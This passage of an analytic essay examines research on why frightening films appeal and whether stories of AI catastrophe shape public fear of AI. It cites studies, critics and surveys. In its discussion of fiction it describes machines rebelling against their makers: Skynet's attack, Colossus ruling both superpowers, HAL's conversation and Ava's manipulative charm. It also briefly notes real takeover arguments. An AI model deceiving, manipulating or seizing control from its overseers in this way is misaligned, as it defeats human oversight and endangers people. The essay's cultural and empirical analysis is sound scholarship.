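Each character's strength combines three ratings: ability to hurt others, ability to withstand harm, and motivation and persistence. The researchers square the three ratings, average the squares and take the square root (the root mean square). This gives extra weight to high ratings, on the theory that one overwhelming quality can decide a fight. Environmental hostility is how dangerous the setting would be even without the antagonist. The researchers rate it from 1 to 10, then rescale it to run from 0.5 to 1.5, so that a safe setting lowers the index and a dangerous one raises it. Threat presence is how much the audience feels the antagonist's influence throughout the film.

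Suppose that a killing machine hunts an untrained but determined civilian in one film, and an experienced soldier in another. These ratings are invented for illustration and do not come from the paper:

| | Machine | Civilian | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to hurt others | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Ability to withstand harm | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Motivation and persistence | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Strength (root mean square) | 9.35 | 4.73 | 8.35 |

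Both films have a hostility of 7, which rescales to about 1.17, and a threat presence of 9. Before any further adjustment, the results are:

- machine against civilian: (9.35 ÷ 4.73) × 1.17 × 9 ≈ 20.8
- machine against soldier: (9.35 ÷ 8.35) × 1.17 × 9 ≈ 11.8

The machine is the same in both films, but the civilian's film scores almost twice as high as the soldier's. The civilian's determination lowers the score considerably. With a 3 for motivation as well, the score would rise to about 32.7, because the civilian would have no advantages. If the machine and the original civilian met in the safest possible place, the score would fall to about 8.9, below the score for the soldier in the dangerous place. The researchers then standardize the scores and compress the highest ones, which makes films easier to compare but doesn't change their order.

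Dubourg and Scrivner applied the index to 691 films, 73 of them horror. Horror films scored higher than thrillers, action films, fantasy and romance, and romance scored lowest. Horror films also differed as expected on each of the four ingredients, with weaker protagonists, stronger antagonists, more constant threats and more hostile settings. Mysteries also had strong villains and persistent threats, but their protagonists were better able to look after themselves.

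Among films that were not horror, those that IMDb users had tagged with fear-related keywords also scored higher on the index, on average, than those without. The researchers tried 36 versions of the formula to check that the results did not depend on one. All 36 distinguished horror from other films, and 32 distinguished non-horror films with fear keywords from those without. The four that failed the second test used only the ratio of strengths, not setting or threat presence. So in ordinary dramas and thrillers, being outmatched may matter less than how often the threat appears and where.

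A stronger test compared the index with viewers' heart rates. The price-comparison company MoneySuperMarket records these during horror films each year and ranks the films by how scary they are. Across 56 of these films, Dubourg and Scrivner found that higher index scores went with larger average rises in heart rate (p = .019). If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a link at least this strong about 19 times in 1,000. With 56 films, that p-value corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.31, so the index accounts for about a tenth of the differences in heart-rate rise between films, which is respectable for a formula that ignores music, editing and acting.

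The ratings are the weakest part of the study because nobody watched the films to produce them. The researchers gave each film's title and year to GPT, a language model, which supplied every rating from its training data. A model trained on thousands of reviews calling *The Conjuring* terrifying may rate the demon as stronger for that reason, and the index would then partly measure a film's reputation. The 36 versions don't fix this, because they all use the same ratings. Even the heart-rate test may not be entirely independent. The researchers left out the 2024 results because the model's knowledge ended in the middle of that year, but the earlier rankings could have been in its training data. Human raters who had watched the films without knowing their genre or reputation would provide a much better test, though they would be hard to find for films as well known as *The Exorcist*.

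The index tracks fear, not enjoyment. If the Danish curve holds for films, a viewer might enjoy a film that scores 20.8 more or less than one that scores 11.8, depending on which side of the curve's peak the viewer is on.

In a separate analysis, Dubourg and Scrivner examined liking, using the personalities of more than 3.5 million Facebook users and the films they had "liked". Films with higher scores had fans who were, on average, less agreeable (a correlation of −0.42), less extraverted (−0.37) and slightly more open to experience (0.13). In the survey by Clasen and colleagues, however, enjoyment of horror had almost no relation to agreeableness (0.01) or extraversion (0.05). The two results can both be right, because the Facebook analysis compares the average fan of one film with the average fan of another. Averaging over thousands of people removes most of the individual variation, so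 a weak tendency among individuals can appear as a strong correlation between films, even though knowing that a particular person likes a film is little help in predicting how agreeable they are.

### Horror fans in a real emergency

If frightening films are rehearsals, as the threat simulation theory holds, people who have watched many of them should also cope better when something frightening happens in real life. Researchers were able to test this in early 2020, during the pandemic.

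The popularity of *Contagion* in spring 2020 is the usual evidence that people in danger want stories about that danger. Horror's share of the film market also rose from 12% to almost 24% that year, according to a summary by Aarhus University's Recreational Fear Lab. But cinemas were closed for much of the year and studios postponed many of their biggest films, so horror took a larger share of much smaller sales.

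On 22 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Scrivner asked 126 people how interested they were in watching various kinds of film over the next week compared with usual, on a scale from 1 (much less) to 7 (much more). Pandemic films averaged 4.13, just above the midpoint, while comedies averaged 4.92, the highest of the six genres. Answers varied more for pandemic films than for any other genre. People high in morbid curiosity were more interested than others in pandemic films, but morbid curiosity was more strongly linked to interest in scary and supernatural films. This is surprising if they wanted information about the current threat. Scrivner suggests that they may have been escaping into the films they find most comfortable, or that some of them counted zombie films, which are often about infection, as scary films rather than pandemic films.

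A month later, in April 2020, Scrivner, Johnson and colleagues ran a larger test, an online survey of Americans reported in *Pandemic practice* (2020). They analyzed answers from 310 participants, who rated how much they considered themselves fans of ten genres. The researchers combined three of these (zombie, apocalyptic and alien-invasion films) and called them "prepper" genres, because all three show the sort of chaos that might follow a real disaster.

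They measured three outcomes, each by asking people to agree or disagree with statements on a seven-point scale:

- **Preparedness** included having known early on what to buy and having predicted how bad things would get.
- **Psychological distress** included sleeping badly and being more anxious, depressed or irritable than usual.
- **Positive resilience** included finding things to laugh about and feeling positive about the future.

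The analysis adjusted for sex, age, income and five broad personality traits. The models for horror and prepper fans also adjusted for how much people liked films in general, since someone who enjoys all films will enjoy zombie films too. In the table, *b* is the change in the outcome for each extra point of fandom or morbid curiosity.

| | Preparedness | Distress | Positive resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
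| Fans of prepper genres | b = 0.11, p = .014 | b = −0.11, p = .030 | b = 0.05, p = .098 |
| Horror fans | b = 0.05, p = .134 | b = −0.10, p = .006 | b = 0.03, p = .225 |
| Morbid curiosity | b = 0.02, p = .841 | b = −0.06, p = .483 | b = 0.20, p < .001 |

Fans of prepper genres reported more preparedness and less distress, but no significant gain in positive resilience. The differences are modest. Someone at the top of the fan scale would score about two thirds of a point higher on preparedness than someone at the bottom. These fans were "more resilient" only in the sense that they reported less distress. PsyPost's *Horror fandom linked to reduced psychological distress amid the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that horror and prepper fans were no more likely than anyone else to agree that they felt positive about the future.

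Scrivner and colleagues suggest that films about disasters teach specific lessons, while horror gives people practice in controlling fear. The table seems to fit this, since prepper fandom predicts preparedness (0.11) and horror fandom doesn't (0.05), but the study reports no test of whether the first estimate is reliably larger than the second. The results for pandemic films fit better. People who had seen several or many reported being better prepared than people who had seen none, but they were no less distressed. The researchers had expected them to be less distressed too.

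The table contains nine tests, and the more tests researchers run, the more likely chance is to produce a result below the usual threshold of .05. A strict correction divides the threshold by nine, which gives about .006. The result linking morbid curiosity to positive resilience is well below that threshold, the result for horror fans' lower distress is right at it, and both results for prepper fans are above it. The correction is arguably too strict for results that researchers predicted in advance. Scrivner and colleagues describe the prepper findings as predicted, but the three predictions listed in their introduction are about horror fans, morbidly curious people and viewers of pandemic films.

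### Did the films help?

Even if the differences are real, the films may not have caused them. People who are not easily upset may enjoy zombie films and also feel less distress in a pandemic. The analysis adjusted for emotional stability, but it measured each personality trait with only two questions, which is too few to remove the influence of temperament completely. The study also didn't measure sensation seeking, which Scrivner and colleagues acknowledge could affect both horror fandom and distress. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already prepare for disasters may be drawn to films about them.

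The measure of preparedness has a separate problem: it relied on people's own reports, and nobody checked what supplies they had. In April 2020, people were asked whether they had seen the crisis coming, which is easy to misremember once it has come. A person who enjoys imagining the collapse of society may also enjoy thinking of themselves as someone who would be ready for it, and this would produce the result even if they were no better prepared than anyone else.

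Interviews from Italy suggest that the same kind of film can affect people in opposite ways. In *Catharsis Through Cinema*, a study of people who watched films and series about disease during the pandemic, Rosanna, 54, found *The Hot Zone* relaxing because the protagonists survive. Rudy, 49, said *Outbreak* was reassuring because he knew good would win. But *Contagion* distressed Leonardo, 45, and made Daniele, 23, very anxious about buses and trains. A handful of interviews can't show how common each reaction is, but these show how fans could benefit on average while other viewers are harmed, which Scrivner and colleagues also consider possible.

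No published study appears to have repeated the April 2020 test with new participants. The researchers sent part of the questionnaire to the same people a month later, and the 244 usable responses were similar to the earlier ones, with correlations of 0.70 for positive resilience and 0.77 for distress. This shows that the questions measure something fairly stable, but not that the link with films would appear in another sample. The follow-up also left out preparedness.

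The closest thing to a replication concerns a different claim. In *The Psychological Benefits of Scary Play in Three Types of Horror Fans* (2022), Scrivner, Andersen and colleagues sorted 256 American horror fans into three types, then found the same types among 258 visitors to a Danish haunted house. The "adrenaline junkies" said they enjoyed themselves at the time, the "white knucklers" felt they had grown as people, and the "dark copers" reported both. Many fans in both countries believe horror is good for them, but their belief is weak evidence that it is.

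For a convincing test, researchers would assign some people to watch disaster films and others to watch something else, then observe how they behaved in an emergency months later. A weaker test would be to record what people watch before a hurricane season and check afterwards who had stored water. Until someone runs such tests, the pandemic study is decent evidence that fans of disaster films said they were coping a little better, but only weak evidence that the films were the reason.

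### The missing AI films

None of these studies isolates stories about AI. The haunted houses had zombies and firing squads. The survey by Clasen and colleagues divided horror into natural and supernatural, and a hostile AI like Skynet doesn't fit neatly into either category. Dubourg and Scrivner included 67 works of science fiction among their 691 films but reported no separate result for films about machines. The April 2020 survey included science fiction only to disguise its purpose, and its "prepper" category doesn't include films about robots.

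Findings about horror may not apply to stories of AI catastrophe, since they don't always apply from one kind of horror to another. Martin gives the example of empathy in *(How) Can We Study Horror Better?*. Psychologists long believed that horror fans had less empathy than other people, largely because of a 2005 review that pooled earlier studies. Two of those studies had used scenes of torture, and when they were excluded the relationship nearly disappeared, so the finding was mostly about people who enjoy watching torture. Martin also complains that researchers tend to choose films arbitrarily and that many older studies relied on small groups of students.

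The vulnerability index is probably the easiest of these tools to apply to AI, because Dubourg and Scrivner have already dealt with a similar difficulty in scoring ghosts. They argue that ghosts count as strong, despite having no muscles, because they are persistent, can do harm and resist every attempt to stop them. The same could be said of a computer with nuclear missiles. *Ex Machina* is harder to score. Ava, the robot, spends most of the film locked in a room, and its most effective weapon is conversation, so a rater would have to decide whether charm counts as an ability to hurt people. The rater would also have to decide whether the protagonist is the programmer, who doesn't notice how vulnerable he is until the end, or Ava, which is threatened by the man who built it.

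## Why the end of the world and the rebellious machine appeal in particular

The vulnerability index and the curve of fear against enjoyment apply to any monster, so they don't explain why so many frightening stories destroy the world rather than one family, or why the enemy is so often something people built. Critics, historians and scholars of religion have tried to explain both, mostly by interpreting the stories. Their claims are hard to test, but comparing each one with a particular film or play at least shows where it doesn't fit.

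### Watching the bomb go off

Most criticism of disaster films starts from Susan Sontag's essay "The Imagination of Disaster" (1965), about the science fiction films of the previous fifteen years. Sontag thought the Second World War had added to the ordinary fear of death a new fear of "collective incineration and extinction which could come any time, virtually without warning". The films expressed this fear openly. In *The Beast from 20,000 Fathoms* (1953), atomic tests in the Arctic free a giant prehistoric lizard from the ice.

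Sontag also thought the films dulled the fear they expressed. *Marrying the Monster* (Tesoro, 2021) explains that a film does this by fitting the end of the world into an hour and a half, making the destruction beautiful to watch, and then having scientists defeat whatever science has set loose. During the disaster, social rank stops mattering and nobody has to go to work. The audience enjoys watching what it fears, and everything returns to normal at the end.

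*Terminator 2* (1991) fits this account almost perfectly. Sarah Connor dreams of a nuclear explosion that burns the children in a Los Angeles playground, a direct image of the fear Sontag describes. By the end, she and her allies have destroyed the research that would have led to Skynet, and she feels hopeful for the first time. *Colossus* fits only half of the account, because it expresses the dread but offers no relief. *Godzilla* (1954) offers only partial relief, although Tesoro lists it among the films where science saves the day. The scientist whose weapon kills the monster chooses to die too, so that nobody can use the weapon again, and a colleague warns that more bomb tests may bring another Godzilla.

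The claim about numbing concerns viewers, and the American horror survey's evidence against catharsis also counts against it. Sontag could answer that she meant the effect of hundreds of films over many years. That may be true, but it can't be tested by studying the films alone.

### An end that keeps moving

*The Sense of an Ending* (Kermode, 1967) offers a more general explanation. People are born and die in the middle of history, without seeing how it began or how it will turn out. They invent a beginning and an end for the whole to make sense of their own short part of it.

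Kermode's example is a clock. It makes the same sound over and over, but people hear "tick-tock", with the tick as a beginning and the tock as an end. In experiments with rhythms like this, listeners could accurately reproduce the gap inside each pair of sounds. They couldn't do the same for the gap between one pair and the next, even when that gap never varied. Kermode takes the tick-tock as a tiny model of a plot, since an expected end gives shape to the time before it. He borrows two Greek words for the difference. *Chronos* is time that merely passes, and *kairos* is a moment that matters because of its relation to the end. (He admits that a biblical scholar, James Barr, had shown that the New Testament doesn't use the words so neatly.)

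The first *Terminator* film illustrates this well. Sarah Connor is a waitress having a bad shift when a soldier from the future tells her that her son, whom she hasn't yet conceived, will lead the human resistance. The coming end of the world makes her unremarkable life the most important one on Earth.

Kermode also wrote that apocalypse "can be disconfirmed without being discredited", meaning that people can go on believing in it after a prediction fails. When the world did not end in the year 1000, some Christians decided that they should have counted from Christ's death rather than his birth, and moved the date to 1033. A book published in 1963 predicted atomic war and a worldwide communist victory in 1964, and Kermode, lecturing in 1965, was sure that its author would not be dismayed.

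The *Terminator* films have also changed the date of their catastrophe. *Terminator 2* put Skynet's attack on 29 August 1997. That day passed quietly, so in *Terminator 3* (2003) the heroes had only postponed the attack, and *Terminator Genisys* (2015) moved it to 2017. Audiences didn't need to believe any of these dates to enjoy the films. In Kermode's terms the films are fictions, which audiences drop when they lose interest, not when the facts contradict them. A fiction becomes a myth when people forget that somebody made it up, so Skynet is a myth to someone who expects it to arrive.

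According to a review in The Spectator (1967), Kermode thought the mood of crisis under the threat of nuclear war was not unique, and that people had felt something like it throughout history. Sontag disagreed, and thought the mid-century had changed something permanently. Both could be right, since the feeling is old but missiles created a real means of destroying the world. But Kermode's theory is rather too broad to explain the particular appeal of the end of the world, because a wedding or the verdict in a murder trial also ends a plot and gives meaning to what came before. He suggests that the end of the world stands for each person's own death, which might explain why people pick that ending over a wedding, but he offers no evidence for this.

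### A clean slate and something to do

Dread may be only part of the attraction. A collapse frees people from debts, bosses and dull jobs, and it gives an ordinary person a chance to matter. Torry (1991) found a similar wish in 1950s films, which turned the nuclear threat into an opportunity to fulfil America's old promise of a new and better world. In *When Worlds Collide* (1951), the new world is literally another planet. A passing star destroys the Earth, but a few dozen people, who grieve only briefly, escape by rocket to a planet that is green and empty.

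Stories of AI takeover usually offer the fantasy of becoming a hero without the fantasy of a fresh start. In *The Matrix*, Neo goes from office worker to savior of humanity, but the real world he wakes up in is ruined, and the machines still occupy it, whereas a plague would have left it empty. Life there is bad enough, including the food, that one of his crewmates betrays the others to return to the simulation. *WALL-E* is an exception, since its passengers take their ship back from the autopilot, return to Earth and start planting. Viewers who mainly want a fresh start would probably prefer stories about zombies or a virus, which leave the houses standing.

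Jones, in *Why we love the escapism of apocalyptic dramas*, draws more directly on viewers. Jones, a marketing researcher at the University of Birmingham, worked with colleagues who interviewed people about binge-watching television while the real world was changing around them. The interviewees wanted an escape that would also help them make sense of things. Jones thinks viewers of series such as *Paradise*, *Silo* and *Zero Day* watch from a safe distance, assume catastrophes happen to others, and take hope from endings in which someone averts the disaster. But Jones also cites the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's idea that some people enjoy imagining their own annihilation. Viewers may well differ in this way, but together the two ideas would fit a story whether or not the disaster is averted.

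People's predictions about their own tastes don't help much either. In *Daydreaming of Apocalypse*, Mussgnug recalls a survey of more than a thousand readers that Penguin published in June 2020. Sixty percent had no interest in stories about the pandemic, and a quarter said they would never pick up a dystopian novel again. The genre thrived, although commentators had concluded it was finished. The readers may still have been right about themselves, because the remaining three quarters are enough to sustain a genre.

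### Judgment and renewal

The word "apocalypse" originally meant an unveiling, and it referred to texts in which God reveals what is to come. In Jewish and Christian apocalypses, God ends a corrupt world, judges the people in it and makes a better world for those who deserve it.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found the same structure in popular books about AI by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarize what he calls "Apocalyptic AI", which divides the world into mind and body, or machine and biology. Its believers feel trapped in biology because brains learn slowly and bodies die. They expect a glorious world of computation to replace this one, and they plan to enter it by uploading their minds into machines. The timetable also resembles the one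 in Revelation, where Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction. In the AI version, technology creates a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life. Beth Singler, an anthropologist who contributed to the same symposium, argues that hopeful and despairing visions of AI both grow out of anxiety.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, breaks the pattern into six steps and applies each to AI:

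1. **A soiled state:** human bodies and minds are flawed.
2. **Prophecy:** AI will free people from them.
3. **Tribulation:** people lose their jobs and society is thrown into turmoil.
4. **Existential risk:** a superintelligence that doesn't share human values could end humanity.
5. **Intervention:** a brilliant technologist, in the place of God, solves the problem.
6. **Utopia:** there is abundance, and people live forever as digital minds.

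Thelot then asks who would be saved, and suspects that it would be whoever could afford it.

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* has the prophecy, the tribulation and a promised son who will save humanity, but it has no judgment, because Skynet kills good and bad people alike. *R.U.R.* fits the religious pattern far better, because some are judged worthy and the world begins again, though without people. The robots spare only one man, a builder named Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do. In the last scene, two robots have fallen in love, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve.

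The pattern fits researchers' warnings less well. Carlsmith's six premises end with humanity losing power for good, and nobody is saved. Geraci's account is mainly about people who looked forward to the change, and it fits Kurzweil's hopes much better than the fear that AI will kill everyone.

Thelot goes further, concluding that because the warnings resemble old prophecies, they deserve less weight in policy and are more interesting as signs of buried anxieties. This doesn't follow. One of Thelot's own examples of the pattern is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. A real asteroid on course for Earth would produce the same pattern of prophecy, panic and hope of rescue, and it would still need diverting. Thelot's list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world is a better argument, and it is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date. But the list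 could only contain failures, because nobody would have survived a correct prediction to record it. Most of the predictions also rested on scripture, so their failure is little evidence against arguments based on how AI systems behave.

### The zombie and the machine as enemies

Zombies and machines both come in large numbers and don't get tired, and heroes are free to destroy them. A hero can shoot a zombie without guilt because the person it used to be is gone, but that person may have been a neighbour or a wife. In *Night of the Living Dead* (1968), a girl dies, rises and kills her own mother, who can't bring herself to fight back. The Terminator was never a person, so Sarah Connor can crush it in a factory press without mourning it.

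Some AI films stretch this permission a long way. In *The Matrix*, the machines' agents can take over the body of anyone still connected to the simulation, so the heroes treat all of those people as potential enemies. They shoot their way through a lobby full of security guards, ordinary humans who don't know they are in a simulation, and the film makes the shootout look wonderful. *Blade Runner* (1982) doesn't give viewers this permission. Its hero hunts replicants, artificial people who are almost impossible to tell from real ones, and few viewers are likely to cheer when he shoots one in the back as she runs away.

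Zombies don't plan, so most of the drama has to come from the survivors, who quarrel over who guards the door and who is hiding a bite. A machine can create drama itself because it can lie, bargain and wait. HAL's conversation is more frightening than anything a zombie could do in its place. Zombie films may teach viewers to store food and water, but those supplies wouldn't help against Colossus.

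The two enemies differ most in who is to blame for them. In *Night of the Living Dead*, people on news broadcasts blame radiation from a space probe, but nobody confirms it. Tesoro finds the same vagueness in the monster films of the 1950s, where science causes the disaster but no one person is guilty and everyone is equally a victim. A rebellious machine always has a maker, usually a named person with an office. In *Terminator 2* it is Miles Dyson, a likeable engineer whose work will lead to Skynet. Sarah Connor goes to his house to kill him and wounds him, but she can't go through with it in front of his family. He then helps her destroy his research and dies doing it.

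A story about AI catastrophe gives the audience someone to blame and suggests that the disaster could have been avoided. That makes it satisfying in a way that a story about a plague is not. It also raises the awkward possibility that the machine is justified in rebelling if its makers are at fault.

### *R.U.R.* and the right to revolt

Čapek's word "robot" comes from *robota*, the Czech word for the unpaid labour that serfs owed their lords. In *R.U.R.*, an island factory makes robots from something like flesh and ships them all over the world. The factory's manager, Domin, expects them to abolish poverty and hard work. When a visitor named Helena wants to free them, the managers assure her that robots don't want anything. She later persuades one of the factory's scientists to make some of them more human, and those robots lead the revolt.

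In *Enslaved Minds*, Dihal reads the play alongside *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels as stories of slave revolt. Dihal argues that people have always dreamed of a life of ease, and that those who got one did it by making an exploited underclass do the work. Giving the work to machines raised no moral problem while the machines only supplied physical strength. But if enslaved people were right to rebel, machines with minds might be right to rebel too.

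The play strongly supports this reading. Domin's company buys and sells thinking beings, and its assurance that they have no wishes is what slave owners said about the people they owned. The play supports a reading as a workers' revolution nearly as well. Čapek wrote it three years after the Russian Revolution, and the robots print a leaflet addressed to the robots of the world, much as Marx and Engels had addressed the workers. But human workers revolt first. They smash the robots that have taken their jobs, and people arm the robots as strike-breakers to put them down.

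The same events could also leave an audience with a slave owner's fear of slaves rather than sympathy for them. The robots kill almost everybody, including Helena, who had wanted to free them, and the play spends much of its time with the besieged humans as they wait to die. The text supports both readings, which may be part of why it has lasted.

Reading the revolt as emancipation is much less convincing for stories about military computers. Colossus never asks for freedom, only to get on with the job it was given. Dihal's three examples are all about artificial people made to serve. If they had included the missile computers, revolt would have looked less like emancipation and more like the result of a badly written order.

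### Four hopes that turn into fears

A larger selection reduces the risk that a critic has picked only works that fit the argument. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorts the findings into four hopes, each paired with a fear. The last column of the table adds an example of each pair.

| Hope | Fear | Example |
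|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), where a woman with an artificial body wonders whether she is still a person |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | *R.U.R.*, where people stop working and then stop having children |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another | *Her* (2013), where a lonely man falls in love with his operating system |
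| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against its owners | *Colossus*, where a weapon aimed at the Soviet Union ends up ruling both sides |

Control connects each hope to its fear, and the more fully the hope is realized, the worse it would be to lose control. A country that builds an unbeatable weapon is safer than it has ever been for as long as the weapon obeys. If the weapon stops obeying, the country faces an unbeatable enemy, even if nothing else about the weapon has changed.

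This is probably the best available explanation of what sets the machine apart from other enemies. Nobody wants a zombie or an asteroid, but most people want things a machine might provide, such as less work, a longer life and protection from their enemies. Like a folk tale about three wishes, a takeover story can therefore begin by giving its characters what they asked for and let the audience see the catch first.

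The pairs overlap more than the table suggests. *R.U.R.* could go in at least two rows, since governments in the play also buy robots as soldiers. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal had the same problem in *Scary Robots* when they turned the scheme into questions for the public. Their wording for obsolescence mentioned relationships and socializing as well as jobs, which mixed it up with alienation. They call this an oversight, but it may also be a sign that people who fear being replaced don't much care which part of their life it happens in.

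### What a film can reveal about its audience

Anyone can check against the works themselves that rebellious machines usually have identifiable makers, that Thelot's six steps appear in books about AI, and that the date of Skynet's attack keeps moving. Interpretation can establish patterns like these quite securely, and more so from 300 works than from three.

A film's content can't establish why a particular person bought a ticket. Most critics, for example, have taken *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956), in which emotionless copies replace the people of a small town, as a warning about communism. Tesoro quotes the critic M. Keith Booker, who thinks the copies could equally represent the pressure to conform within American society. If both readings fit every scene, the scenes can't show which fear brought people to the cinema in 1956, and some people probably went for unrelated reasons,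 such as a date.

Even a single viewer can interpret the same film in different ways. Tesoro watched *Aliens* (1986) as a teenager and remembered it as frantic action, full of guns and burning buildings. Watching it again years later, Tesoro found a story about motherhood and people looking after one another. Anyone who wants to know what *The Terminator* meant to its audience will have to ask the audience, preferably before they have read a critic's interpretation.

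### Stories from outside the English-speaking world

Cave and colleagues say their scheme describes "Anglophone Western narratives", but the stories may come from an even narrower group. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Singler agrees that "dystopia can be fun" but complains that most stories about AI are written for and by young white men. Syed Mustafa Ali similarly criticises Geraci's account of Apocalyptic AI for leaving out race and colonialism, and Geraci and Robinson accept that this is a serious criticism. If a story about losing control to one's servants appeals most to people who are used to being served, critics who study only those people's favourite stories could wrongly conclude that everyone shares the fear.

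The fear also appears outside the English-speaking world, as in the Czech *R.U.R.* and the German *Metropolis*. The usual comparison is with Japan, which is supposed to like robots. Its most famous fictional ones are Astro Boy, a heroic robot child, and Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a hapless schoolboy. People often attribute this fondness to Shinto and Buddhist traditions that distinguish less sharply between living things and objects.

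The contrast is too neat, because Japanese writers have imagined the same catastrophes. Osamu Tezuka, who created Astro Boy, also drew a volume of his comic *Phoenix* in which supercomputers govern the last human cities. Two of them quarrel and start a nuclear war that destroys humanity. Tezuka began publishing it in 1967, three years before *Colossus* reached cinemas. *Ghost in the Shell* and *Godzilla* are Japanese too. Japanese writers may imagine such catastrophes less often, or with less blame and more sadness, but a few famous titles can't settle that. Someone would need to go through a few hundred Japanese works, as Cave and Dihal did for English ones, and then do the same for India, Nigeria and Brazil, which the usual comparison leaves out.

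## Surveys that link what people watch to what they expect of AI

Critics can show how often machines rebel on screen, but finding out whether this leads viewers to expect a real rebellion requires asking them. Researchers have proposed three main ways a story could change that expectation.

Cultivation theory holds that long exposure to a medium's recurring images shifts viewers' picture of the real world towards those images. George Gerbner developed it in the 1970s to explain the effects of television. Someone who watches crime dramas every night sees murder far more often than it happens in real life, and may come to think the streets are more dangerous than they are, even if no single episode persuades them of it. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people who have watched dozens of robot uprisings will be more likely to expect a real one than people who have watched two.

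Narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, seems to make audiences more open to the beliefs the story implies. A viewer worried about whether Sarah Connor will get out of the factory is not checking whether Skynet makes sense. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which the most absorbed people formed beliefs closer to the story's and thought better of its hero. If transportation works this way, one gripping film could change a viewer's beliefs more than a hundred that bored them.

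The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It often works, since common things are usually easy to remember, but it misleads people when an example is memorable for some other reason. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* mentions an argument that this habit makes people neglect new kinds of risk, which have no famous historical examples. AI takeover has none either, so a film might provide the example people think of. Someone who hasn't seen the film could still get the example from jokes about Skynet.

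To tell these routes apart, researchers would have to ask people how much they watch, how absorbed they were and what comes to mind first. Few surveys cover more than one of these.

### Watching more and fearing more

The best test of cultivation is a 2015 survey by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee of a random sample of 1,541 American adults. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction, robots and AI, describes the survey. Liang and Lee asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how often they watched science fiction on television and at the cinema, and asked how much they feared autonomous robots and AI. About 26% reported moderate or high fear. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences.

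The link is weak, although Pintér calls it moderate. *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2024) gives the correlation as 0.06 (p = .03), which means that viewing accounts for about a third of 1% of the differences in fear. Liang and Lee's survey was large enough to detect links too weak to matter much. If they had divided their sample into heavier and lighter viewers, roughly 52% of the heavier viewers would have been in the more fearful half, compared with 48% of the lighter ones.

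A defender of cultivation theory could reasonably object that the survey question is too broad. If only films about AI takeover frighten people, asking about all science fiction would hide most of the effect. The same objection applies to nearly every survey in this field.

Paul Brewer and colleagues (2022) measured support for AI rather than fear of it. In their national American survey, which Pintér also describes, 13% of respondents talked about AI as a Pandora's box, 9% talked about it as social progress, and 11% mentioned science fiction, such as the *Terminator* films, HAL or *Star Trek*. Watching science fiction did not by itself predict whether people supported AI. Science fiction fans who followed technology news were more supportive, while fans who often talked about technology with other people were less so. Perhaps technology news is more optimistic than those conversations. But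 results that appear only in particular combinations of variables can easily arise by chance, so this one needs to be replicated. Support for AI is also a poor measure of what people expect from it, since someone can think an AI takeover is possible and still want better medical software.

A survey in Italy by Laura Sartori and Giulia Bocca found much more fear of AI among people born between 1997 and 2003 than among older people. Pintér reports that Sartori and Bocca partly blame dystopian series and films such as *Black Mirror*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina*. This explanation is a guess, because that generation differs from its parents in many other ways, including having more working years left that AI could disrupt. In the American survey by Nader and colleagues, younger people were more optimistic than older people.

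The two reviews disagree about what the evidence shows. Duan and colleagues conclude that negative portrayals in science fiction "significantly increase fear and anxiety towards AI", but their strongest evidence on viewing and fear is the correlation of 0.06. They kept nine studies from 1,650 search results, though the review also gives the number as eight. At least four of the nine did not survey the public about what they watched. One is a philosophical book, although Duan and colleagues had limited their review to journal articles, one is about teaching ethics through science fiction, one is Cave and Dihal's classification of hopes and fears, and one analyses newspaper coverage of a Go match. Duan and colleagues also attribute the 26% figure to an unrelated 2011 article on the ethics of robotics.

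Pintér covers much of the same research and concludes that science fiction's influence on the public is complex and depends heavily on context. This fits the evidence much better, though "complex" can also mean that the effects are small and inconsistent. Pintér mentions one stronger result, a link between watching science fiction and opposing autonomous weapons, from a survey about "killer robots" that was also an experiment.

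### Worried people and worrying films

Even if surveys found a strong link between watching films about AI and fearing it, the films might not be the cause. People who already fear AI may seek out the films (reverse causation), or a third factor, such as an interest in technology, may lead people both to watch *Ex Machina* and to read about AI risk.

An invented example shows that reverse causation can produce a large link between watching and worrying. Suppose films about an AI takeover don't change anyone's beliefs. Of 1,000 people, 200 already worry about a takeover and 800 don't. The worried people find the subject interesting, so 60% of them watch the films, compared with 30% of the others. That makes 360 viewers, 120 of them worried, and 640 non-viewers, 80 of them worried. A survey would find that 33% of viewers and 12.5% of non-viewers worry about a takeover.

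There are good reasons to expect people who already worry about AI to seek out films about it. Threat simulation theory implies that they should be the most eager viewers, and Clasen and colleagues found a similar pattern among believers in the paranormal, who slightly preferred supernatural horror.

Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are already worried about AI, and that only 20% of them watch the films because the rest find them unbearable, compared with 40% of the others. Suppose also that the films make one in ten of the previously unworried viewers worried, which adds 32 worried people. Then 72 of the 360 viewers (20%) are worried, compared with 160 of the 640 non-viewers (25%), so the films would appear calming in a survey even though they increased worry. A weak link like the one Liang and Lee found could therefore reflect a larger effect partly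 hidden by selection, or no effect at all.

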